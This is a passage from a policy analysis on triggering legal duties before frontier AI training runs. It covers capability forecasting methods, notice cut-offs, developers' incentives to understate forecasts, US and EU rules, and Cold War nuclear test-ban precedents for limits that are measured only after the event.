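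Later loss forecasts have been much better. Marin, an open research project, built a series of models called Delphi with a single training recipe. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team recorded a forecast before its largest run, of 10²³ FLOP. The forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasting methods on the same series, fitting them to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and testing them on seven runs of 10²¹ to 10²³. The choice of method alone changed the average error more than twentyfold, from 0.009 for the best to 0.204 for the worst. The average error was 0.018 for Marin's own forecast and 0.149 for the Hoffmann formula.

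Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that Marin also forecast a loss of 2.252 for a later run and that the model's actual loss was lower. For a regulator, this error is worse than the opposite one, because a model that beats its forecast may cross a trigger that nobody expected it to reach.

### From loss to task scores

A regulator cannot tell from a loss forecast whether a model will be able to break into a network. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success rate on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth. OpenAI published the forecast curves but not GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the forecasts. It also conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

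The hardest abilities to forecast are those that seem to appear suddenly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) summarises the dispute about them. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, on which models below a certain size perform close to chance and show no trend. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps can disappear when the tasks are scored differently. For example, if a task has 20 steps and counts as solved only when every step is right, raising accuracy on each step from 80 to 90 to 95 percent raises the share of tasks solved from 1 to 12 to 36 percent, so steady improvement on the steps looks like a jump in the task score. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that other jumps remain however the tasks are scored.

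Smoother scoring helps a forecaster less than it seems to, because a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether the whole attack works. In the 20-step example, a forecast of 95 percent accuracy per step, plus or minus 2 points, means the model will solve between 23 and 54 percent of the tasks.

Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found steady, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. Experimental details also mattered. Scores on a test of everyday reasoning followed a clean curve in one research group's setup but rose and fell in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may overcome these problems. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that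 loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pre-training data stays the same, but developers often change their data between generations.

Some of the 2026 work is more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026) predicts accuracy directly for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in its experiments. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. The main obstacle is that small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend, so the researchers give the models hints. One method shows part of a worked solution, and another lets a stronger model influence the choice of each word. Scores then rise smoothly with the amount of help, even for small models. The researchers fit one curve to compute and help together and use it to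 predict the score of a large model with no help.

They tested this on the Delphi models and a set of school mathematics problems. Using runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the 10²³ FLOP model's score of 25.9 percent to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same runs was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when runs of up to 10²² FLOP were added. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's worst forecast was a score near 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent.

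This is the best evidence that a capability forecast could support a duty, but it has limits. Van Adrichem and colleagues' mean error on the Delphi series rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each budget instead of averaging repeated runs. The method needs tests with verified solutions, and they did not try it on safety evaluations. The large models already existed, so nobody had to commit to a forecast in advance.

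*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the best models can score after post-training, by drawing a line that 98 percent of models should fall below at each level of pre-training compute. When checked against later releases, the share below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the target on four of six tests, but in advanced mathematics newer models kept rising above it. For a pre-training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, the paper puts the attainable score on hard mathematics problems at 54 percent. A regulator could produce such an estimate without the developer's help, since it requires only compute figures and public scores. But Zhang and colleagues tested the line over time only within the range of compute they had already observed, so it is no guide to a run larger than any before.

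Other methods use results from the run itself. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicts scores after 1.4 million training steps from checkpoints up to step 80,000. On a sentence-completion test, the method's typical error was 0.3 points, against 9.4 for a forecast from loss. On a set of yes-or-no questions, however, a forecast from compute did slightly better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also relies on scores from earlier in the same run. These methods can't inform a notice due before the run starts, but they could correct an earlier forecast when the run is about 6 percent complete.

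### Gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of what recent models can do, and forecasters know least about it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how scores rise during this phase. They fit a curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^k)

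R is the share of problems solved after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and M is the ceiling that R approaches. H is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets the steepness. If k is 2, a run that uses twice H makes 80 percent of the possible gain.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours and extended to 100,000 closely matched the later results. For a larger model, the curve was extended from 16,000 to 45,000 chip-hours. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. But the problems used for checking came from the same collection as the training problems, so these results do not establish how well the curve would forecast scores on other tests. The ceiling also depended on the recipe. With one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised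 it from 0.52 to 0.61.

More importantly for a legal duty, Khatri and colleagues needed the first third or half of a run to forecast the rest. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar range, with forecasts that were reliable up to twice the compute already used for mathematics and average scores, but more variable for coding and planning. It adds that most runs end before scores level off. A curve with a ceiling and a line that keeps rising may therefore fit early results almost equally well, although they predict different final scores.

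A forecast from the training plan would need one scaling law covering both pre-training and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) proposes one and tests it by leaving out each model size in turn. The largest model it measured has 680 million parameters, and the 120-billion-parameter model is about 180 times bigger. The paper warns that errors beyond the measured sizes should be at least as large as those in its tests.

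| Forecast | Distance extended | Error | Possible before the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, one recipe (Marin) | 300 times the compute | 0.2 percent | Yes, and recorded in advance |
| School mathematics, with hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times the compute | 3 points; 13 without hints | Yes, but tested afterwards |
| Sentence completion (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*) | 18 times the steps | 0.3 points | No |
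| Reinforcement learning (Khatri and colleagues) | 2 to 2.8 times the compute | Close match; ceiling varied by about 2 points between repeats | No |

### How likely must a crossing be?

No forecast is certain, so a law has to decide how much doubt is enough to require notice. Let p be the probability that the run crosses the trigger, c the cost of a needless notice and h the cost of a missed one. If the developer notifies, the expected cost is (1 − p)c, because the notice is needless only if the run stays below the trigger. If it does not notify, the expected cost is ph. Notifying is the better choice when ph is at least (1 − p)c, which means when

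p ≥ c / (c + h)

Suppose the law requires notice of any run that raises a model's score by more than 10 points, and the developer forecasts a gain of 8 points with a standard deviation of 5. The trigger is 0.4 standard deviations above the forecast, so if forecast errors are normally distributed, the probability of crossing it is about 34 percent. At that probability, the developer should notify if a missed notice does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a needless one. If a missed notice does nine times as much harm, the developer should notify whenever the probability exceeds 10 percent, which here means any forecast gain above about 3.6 points.

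The legislature has to set this cut-off because the developer bears most of c and the public bears most of h. The cut-off should also depend on the duty. Suppose missing a dangerous run would do 100 units of harm. If a needless notification costs 1 unit, the cut-off is about 1 percent, but if needlessly waiting for authorization costs 100 units in idle chips and delay, it is 50 percent. A 34 percent chance would then justify requiring notification but not authorization. When the European Commission applies the idea to compute, it asks only whether the provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, without using a number.

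The rule works only if the forecasts are fairly accurate. If errors are normally distributed, the hinted forecasts' median error of 4.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.4, and the ordinary method's 21 points to about 31. When a developer forecasts no gain, the chance of gaining more than 10 points is then about 6 percent with the hinted method's accuracy and 37 percent with the ordinary method's. With the ordinary method, a cut-off of 10 percent for that chance would therefore cover practically every run. Real errors may also be more extreme than a normal distribution allows, as the forecast near 100 percent for a model that scored 12 suggests.

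### Forecasts as evidence under the EU guidelines

European law already lets providers use capability forecasts, but only to argue that a duty does not apply to them. Paragraphs 33 to 42 of the European Commission's guidelines explain how a provider can use these forecasts to contest the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When a provider notifies the Commission, it should include what it knows about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, such as benchmark results forecast from scaling analyses. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that affects capability, such as the architecture, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use.

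The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must be substantiated and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A forecast slightly below the leading models would be unlikely to do that. If the best model scores 60 on a test and the provider forecasts 55, with the standard deviation of 6.4 from the hinted forecasts, its model still has about a 22 percent chance of reaching 60. A forecast of 30 would be far more persuasive.

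The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the field advances. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A provider cannot avoid classification by citing safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a systemic risk that still exists.

Filing these arguments does not suspend any duty. If the Commission rejects them, the provider's obligations apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, and a provider that waited for the decision before complying will have been in breach. This is sensible, because the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response before deciding, and a weak forecast could otherwise delay the duties by months. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider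 must notify again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Adding a reinforcement-learning phase that raises the expected scores would seem to count as a substantial change.

No equivalent rule brings a model in because of its forecast capability. If the provider planning 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP forecasts that its model will match the best in the world, it has no duty to notify, because on the Commission's reading only compute currently triggers notification. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative. It can also add benchmarks to the legal criteria, and a forecast that a model would meet one of them could then trigger notification, as a compute estimate does now.

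### How a developer could lower its forecast

If a developer can avoid a duty by forecasting low, it has a reason to do so, and it may not need to lie. It could choose a benchmark on which its current model already scores 93 percent, where a gain of 10 points is impossible, or one of the many tasks on which scores do not rise steadily with scale. The authority should therefore name the tests and replace them as scores approach the maximum. It must also set the number of attempts per problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on one hard test by average score and by whether any of 50 attempts succeeded, and found that the two rankings were almost unrelated. Naming several tests makes evasion harder but produces more needless notices. If each of five independent tests has a 10 percent chance of crossing its trigger, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent.

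Companies can also manipulate the baseline. Suppose a company's public model scores 50, an unreleased one scores 57, and it forecasts 62 for the next. The gain is 12 points over the public model but only 5 over the unreleased one. A company could also split the work into two runs that each gain 6 points. The remedy is to measure gains from the last model for which the company gave notice, or to use a fixed score as the trigger.

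Choosing the method is a harder problem. A developer could try five methods and submit the lowest result, or train several small models and leave out the best. Prescribing a single method would prevent developers from choosing the one with the lowest result, but the authority would have to specify it in great detail. The usual fitting procedure for the Hoffmann formula starts from 4,500 combinations of initial values, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the grid's limits and spacing are only rules of thumb. The authority might also choose a poor method. If it had prescribed the Hoffmann formula for the Delphi runs, the average error would have been about eight times that of Marin's own forecast. It would be better to prescribe a default and let developers use another method if it has done better on earlier runs. In either case, developers should submit all their small runs, including repeats,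 and forecast again if the recipe changes.

A general-purpose chatbot asked for the forecast instead would be biased towards predicting improvement. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested language models on training curves that had gone flat. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted further improvement in 81 percent of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85 percent, compared with 25 percent for a specialised forecasting program. This bias would at least lead to too many notices rather than too few, but a developer could keep asking until it got a low forecast.

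Developers can also understate their uncertainty. In the example with a forecast of 8 points and a trigger of 10, claiming a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5 lowers the calculated probability of crossing the trigger from 34 percent to about 2 percent. The authority should calculate the standard deviation from the developer's past forecast errors, or from the industry's if the developer is new.

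Scoring past forecasts would discourage this kind of understatement. Each developer would deposit its forecast before the run, as Marin did, and the authority would later compare it with the result. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the run crossed the trigger and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a company states 5 percent for each of ten runs and four of them cross, its average score is 0.36. If it had stated 40 percent for each, its score would have been 0.24. The authority could also correct later forecasts. If a developer's forecasts have been 4 points too low on average, the authority would treat its next forecast of 8 as 12, and the estimated chance of crossing the 10-point trigger would rise from 34 to 66 percent.

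This remedy is slow, because a company that does two large runs a year takes five years to produce ten results. Medium-sized runs would supply more data, but a good record on short extrapolations is only weak evidence of accuracy on long ones, so the authority should score the two separately. A developer could also protect its forecasting record by putting less effort into testing the finished model, so someone else should run the tests.

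Finally, a developer could decline to forecast. If the law covers only those who "know" or "expect" that a model will cross the trigger, it rewards companies for not finding out. The law could instead treat any run above a certain size as crossing the trigger unless the developer submits a forecast. A dozen small runs of 10²⁰ FLOP each, done to make the forecast, would take about 1 percent of the compute of a 10²³ FLOP run. For smaller companies, the authority could use a public estimate instead, such as the 98 percent line of Zhang and colleagues. It would have to update the line often, particularly in mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding it.

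## How have American laws treated runs that are only planned?

American lawmakers have tried capability forecasts only briefly. More often they have combined a compute threshold with the developer's plans. From 2023 the federal government required companies to report planned training, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed duties on developers before a run. President Trump revoked the federal requirement, and California's governor vetoed the bill. The state laws enacted since require very little of a developer before it starts training.

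### Federal reporting and its end

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training them. Dual-use foundation models are broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Companies also had to report their security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

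A company can't know whether a planned model will perform well at dangerous tasks, so the order also set interim compute thresholds. They covered any model that "was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Read literally, this wording excludes planned models because they haven't been trained yet. The duty to report planned activities only makes sense if the thresholds also apply to the compute a company plans to use. The order later uses better wording for foreign customers who train models on American cloud services. That test is whether the model "requires" more than 10²⁶ operations, which a developer can determine from its plan.

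In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to notify the department every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. The rule would thus explicitly cover planned runs, and no one would have to guess at a model's capabilities to apply it. The department would then send questions about the company's training activities, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

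Under the proposal, a company would have to affirm in each of the seven quarters after its last notice that it had nothing to report. A company hiding a planned run would therefore have to lie to the department, which is easier to punish than a failure to write.

However, the quarterly timetable could let a company plan and finish a run between notices. A notice due on 15 April would list everything planned until 15 October. If a company decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May, its next notice would be due on 15 July. By the hardware formula, 100,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so the run could be over before the department heard of it. A duty to report changes of plan within a few days would have fixed this.

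The proposal also counted each training run separately, with no rule for adding several together. It defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data, so a developer could have argued that 8 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning were two runs, both below the threshold.

Another weakness was that the proposed reporting duties depended on what a company "plans", so a company that put off its decision would have had nothing to report. The proposal borrowed its definition of "knowledge" from American export controls, where the word includes awareness of a high probability and a court can infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts, but none of the reporting duties used the word.

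President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department does not appear to have made its proposed reporting rule final. The rule also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. A later president could bring back the reports without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps those powers in force.

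Current federal policy is against requiring approval before training. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 creates a category of covered frontier models, but the Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary, with no formal licensing. According to Mondaq's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licences or permits for developing or releasing models. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

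US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Because the bill restricts deployment, a company could still train such a model without approval.

### SB 1047 and the duty to predict

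As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, California's SB 1047 required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that it would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties. They had to leave a safety margin and allow for modifications after training. Developers who could exclude the possibility were exempt from most of the bill. Others could still train the model, but first they needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol.

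The early bill also covered some models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, if the developer could reasonably expect them to match the benchmark performance of a model trained with that much compute in 2024. This clause would have stopped the law from weakening as training methods improved. But a developer would have had to forecast its model's performance before building it, and compare that forecast with a kind of model that practically nobody had built. In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

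Critics objected that developers could not know such things in advance. Developers that publish their weights would also have to anticipate what strangers might later do to the model. The poor record of capability forecasts supports the objection, especially for dangerous abilities, on which few forecasting methods have been tested.

The bill's supporters could reply that it required reasonable judgement rather than certainty, and that a developer in doubt only had to take precautions. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

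The reply is fair to developers, but it leaves a safety problem. A developer that wrongly predicted its model would be harmless would train a harmful model without the required security or shutdown system. These precautions cost little compared with a run of this size, so it is better to require them for every large run than to rely on a prediction.

The final bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, dropped both the advance determination and the benchmark clause. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as some large modifications of them. Developers had to have the security measures, shutdown system and safety protocol in place before training began. They had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm only before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, when they would have a model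 to test. A developer could therefore meet every duty that applied before training without knowing what the model would be able to do.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after the legislature had already removed the part of its pre-training duties that was hardest to carry out. A California State Assembly analysis of a later bill quotes him rejecting a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose recommendations led to SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen says SB 53 leaves out many of SB 1047's stricter requirements, including those that applied before training.

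### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill originally had two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, but lawmakers later replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

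The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. They place most duties on "large" frontier developers, and New York and Illinois have copied California's revenue threshold of $500 million.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
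|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a developer covered | It has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use enough compute | Same as California | It trains a frontier model or starts training one; the text does not mention intention |
| When a first-time developer can know | From its plan, though coverage begins only when training starts | Same as California | From its plan on a broad reading; only when the total passes 10²⁶ on a narrow one |
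| Duty before training | None tied to the run | Large developers must file a company disclosure statement if any development takes place in the state | Same as New York |
| Duty before internal use | Large developers must follow their own published framework, which has to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company | Same as California | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Duty before or at release | Transparency report | Transparency report; disclosure statement if not already filed | Same as New York |

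Under California's SB 53, the computing power a developer "intends to use" matters only after training has started. A company that has ordered its chips and set a start date for its first run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is not yet a frontier developer. It becomes one on the day the run starts, although the run may not pass the threshold for weeks. Summaries of the law can easily miss the words "intends to use". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, describes frontier developers as entities that "trained or initiated the training" of frontier models.

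A company that has already trained a frontier model is a frontier developer because it "has trained" one, whether or not it plans to train another. Its duties continue between runs. If it is large, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so its protections can apply to a model during training. But the company does not have to tell California before it starts another run. Every three months it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the summary may arrive after that use has started.

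### New York's filing requirement

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closer to imposing a duty before training. Under section 1428, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which covers the amended law, describes the statement as due before development. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same provision.

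The statement registers the company and contains nothing about its runs. It must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The company renews it every two years in New York or every year in Illinois, and can start any number of runs between renewals.

The requirement is also awkward for a company training its first frontier model. The ban does not apply before the run, because the company is not yet a large frontier developer, but it becomes one as soon as training starts and is then operating without a statement. In practice it has to file beforehand, and the law would be clearer if it included this rule.

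Both states might be able to get more information from the statement without new legislation. Besides the items that the law lists, the statement must contain "all the information required by" the state office, so the office could arguably ask for the planned compute and start date of each run. The company would then have to report changes of plan, since a material change in the reported information requires a renewal. Companies might argue in court that this goes beyond a registration requirement, and the statutes leave room for that argument.

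The requirement is weaker still because New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that does all its development elsewhere, for instance on a cluster in Tennessee, can wait until well after training to file, as long as it does so before offering the model in New York.

The Illinois penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. For the run of 29 days on 100,000 chips, that would come to $29,000, while the chips would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required document, if a court agrees that the statement is such a document, but that is still less than 1 percent of the cost of the chips.

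### What Illinois left out

Illinois covers anyone who trains, or "initiates the training of", a frontier model with enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose a company plans a first run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and has completed 4 × 10²⁵. It is already a frontier developer in California and New York because of the compute it intends to use, but in Illinois it can argue that no frontier model exists yet, because the state defines one as a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations.

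The state has a good argument against the narrow reading, under which the law applies only after the model passes the threshold. That reading would make the words "initiates the training of" almost redundant, and courts usually avoid such readings. The choice of reading still matters because large developers must begin annual independent audits in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Under the narrow reading, a company whose run takes two months to reach the threshold would gain two months.

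The laws in California and New York have their own gap, because their intention clause depends on the compute that one person uses. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another continues the training with 2 × 10²⁵ more, the result is a frontier model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. But neither company has used or intends to use 10²⁶ operations, so neither appears to be a frontier developer with respect to that model. The legislatures could close the gap by requiring whoever continues the training to count the compute already used to train the model.

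### Testing intention as a trigger

A developer's intention exists before the run, so a law can impose duties based on it at that stage. But the intention can change, and the developer controls most of the evidence for it.

A company might plan its first large run at 8 × 10²⁵ operations and decide halfway through to extend it to 1.2 × 10²⁶. California's law covers the company from the day of that decision, which may be weeks before the run crosses the threshold. If the company drops the extension a week later, it seems to fall outside the law again, because it has not used enough compute and no longer "intends" to. The company does not have to report either change, so the state does not learn of them.

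A company may also leave the decision open, for example by planning to stop at 8 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the threshold only if the checkpoint does well on certain tests. American courts have sometimes treated a conditional intention as enough. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who meant to seriously harm the driver only if the driver resisted still had the intent the statute required. A court might not apply this reasoning to a civil AI statute, so the legislature should state that a conditional plan to exceed the threshold counts.

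Documents written to fit the law are harder to deal with. A company could approve 9 × 10²⁵ operations, record that it had not decided whether to train further, and approve the rest later, all without writing anything false. The chief engineer may have expected the extension all along, but a company's intention is hard to establish when its managers expected different things and only some wrote anything down.

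Large runs need preparation that is hard to disguise, and cloud providers can check how much compute a customer uses, as Heim and Koessler note. Suppose the company planning a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations has reserved 100,000 H100 chips for 60 days of training. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and even at 20 percent they would just exceed 10²⁶. The company would have to explain why it was paying for so much more compute than it said it needed.

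A chip reservation may have an innocent explanation, because companies use the same chips for failed experiments, several smaller models and serving customers. The reservation is good evidence that a company could exceed the threshold, but weaker evidence that it intended to do so with one model. A budget that assigns the chips to a named project helps show that intent.

The training configuration can reveal even more. Many training recipes shrink the adjustments to the weights over a planned number of steps, so the settings record how long the developer expected to train. Entering a false length would usually make the model somewhat worse. But some newer recipes keep the adjustments the same size until the developer decides to finish, so their settings reveal little about the intended end.

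Employees know about planned runs, but the Illinois law's special whistleblower protections apply only to staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of the people who reserve chips and write budgets would not be in that group, so they would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place.

None of the three laws requires a developer to record its planned compute before a run. The simplest improvement would be to require a dated plan, signed by a senior manager, that states the largest amount of compute the company might use. A legislature could also presume that a company intends to exceed the threshold when the chips reserved for a project could do so at ordinary utilisation. The company could rebut the presumption with records of what the chips were for. The presumption would catch some companies that never meant to train such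 a large model, but the burden on them would be small if the only consequence was a notice.

Legislators could also replace intention with an objective standard, as the European notice rule does by including what a provider can reasonably foresee. New York already uses similar wording for safety incidents. Its 72-hour reporting period can begin when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if the developer has not concluded that one has. If the same law covered anyone who intends or should reasonably expect to use more than 10²⁶ operations, the company that approved 9 × 10²⁵ and postponed the rest could no longer claim to be exempt because it had not yet decided to exceed the threshold.

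## What have older treaties and regulations done when the limit is measured afterwards?

A developer can make an honest, careful forecast and still be wrong, so a law that relies on forecasts needs a rule for when the result differs. Governments faced this problem long before AI. The United States and the Soviet Union capped the size of nuclear explosions, even though their engineers could not predict that size exactly. American power companies have to forecast, before rebuilding a boiler, how much it will pollute afterwards. Biologists have to judge in advance whether an experiment will make a germ more dangerous.

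### A cap on explosions of uncertain size

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own draft. Article I of the treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), prohibits underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. That yield is equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The figure was a political choice. According to a Soviet recollection in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), the negotiators left the threshold blank in the printed text for Nixon and Brezhnev to decide.

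A bomb's designers can calculate its yield in advance, but the actual yield may be higher or lower. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side suggested an understanding about "mistakes" in the spring of 1974. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either country could ask for consultations. The understanding is not in the treaty, but the United States put it on the public record when it sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1976.

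The American government also had to decide what yields to plan for. In 1976 President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told the departments concerned in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding* that the United States would not distinguish between "actual" and "design" yield when interpreting the treaty, and would test at design yields up to 150 kilotons. The government thus did not claim that the treaty limited only design yield, but it left no safety margin below the 150-kiloton limit when choosing design yields.

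If errors are as likely to be high as low, a test designed for exactly 150 kilotons has an even chance of exceeding the limit. A country that did four such tests a year should expect two breaches, which the understanding would allow if they were slight. If the errors had a standard deviation of 10 percent, designers would have to aim for about 129 kilotons to cut the chance of a breach to 5 percent. In practice, a tolerance like this can make the limit apply to the planned amount instead of the actual one. The European Commission's 30 percent margin for compute estimates avoids this because it leaves the threshold for the actual total unchanged.

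As a precaution, Scowcroft wanted the next review of the testing programme to recommend ways of making excess yields less likely, and he told the American ambassador not to name any permissible size of breach. A stated allowance of 20 kilotons, for instance, would have encouraged both countries to treat 170 kilotons as the real limit. The United States also told the Soviet Union that it would examine each breach for signs of a general attempt to exceed the treaty limit. Repeated breaches can reveal such an attempt even when each one has an innocent explanation. If a country held four tests a year designed for 150 kilotons, three or more would exceed the limit in 31 percent of years, compared with about one year in 2,000 if the tests were designed for 129 kilotons.

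### The argument over Soviet yields

The understanding allowed for errors in predicting a yield but not for errors in measuring it. Each country estimated the other's yields from distant seismic recordings, and the strength of the signal depends partly on the rock around the explosion. The original protocol would have improved these estimates by requiring the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some tests for calibration. But neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, although both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit.

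In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists disagreed. The rock deep beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock beneath the main Soviet site, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal in the Soviet Union. An analyst who relied on figures from Nevada would overestimate Soviet yields.

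A small error in measuring a test's seismic magnitude causes a large error in its estimated yield. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, so a reading that is 0.2 too high multiplies the estimate by about 1.85. A lawful test of 130 kilotons would then be estimated at about 240 kilotons. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

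The governments dealt with the problem by measuring each other's explosions at close range. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) credits these Joint Verification Experiments with making ratification possible. A new protocol, agreed in June 1990, gave each government the right to make such measurements.

### Measurement rights tied to the plan

Under the 1990 Protocol, each country had to declare by 1 June how many of its tests in the following year would have planned yields above 35 kilotons and how many above 50. At least 200 days before any test that the other country had a right to check, the testing country had to give the date and place and state whether the planned yield exceeded either figure. The other country then had 20 days to say what checks, if any, it wanted to make.

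If the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors to examine the site and the rock. Above 50 kilotons, it could instead place sensors in a hole near the bomb and calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave. It could also record the explosion at seismic stations on the testing country's territory.

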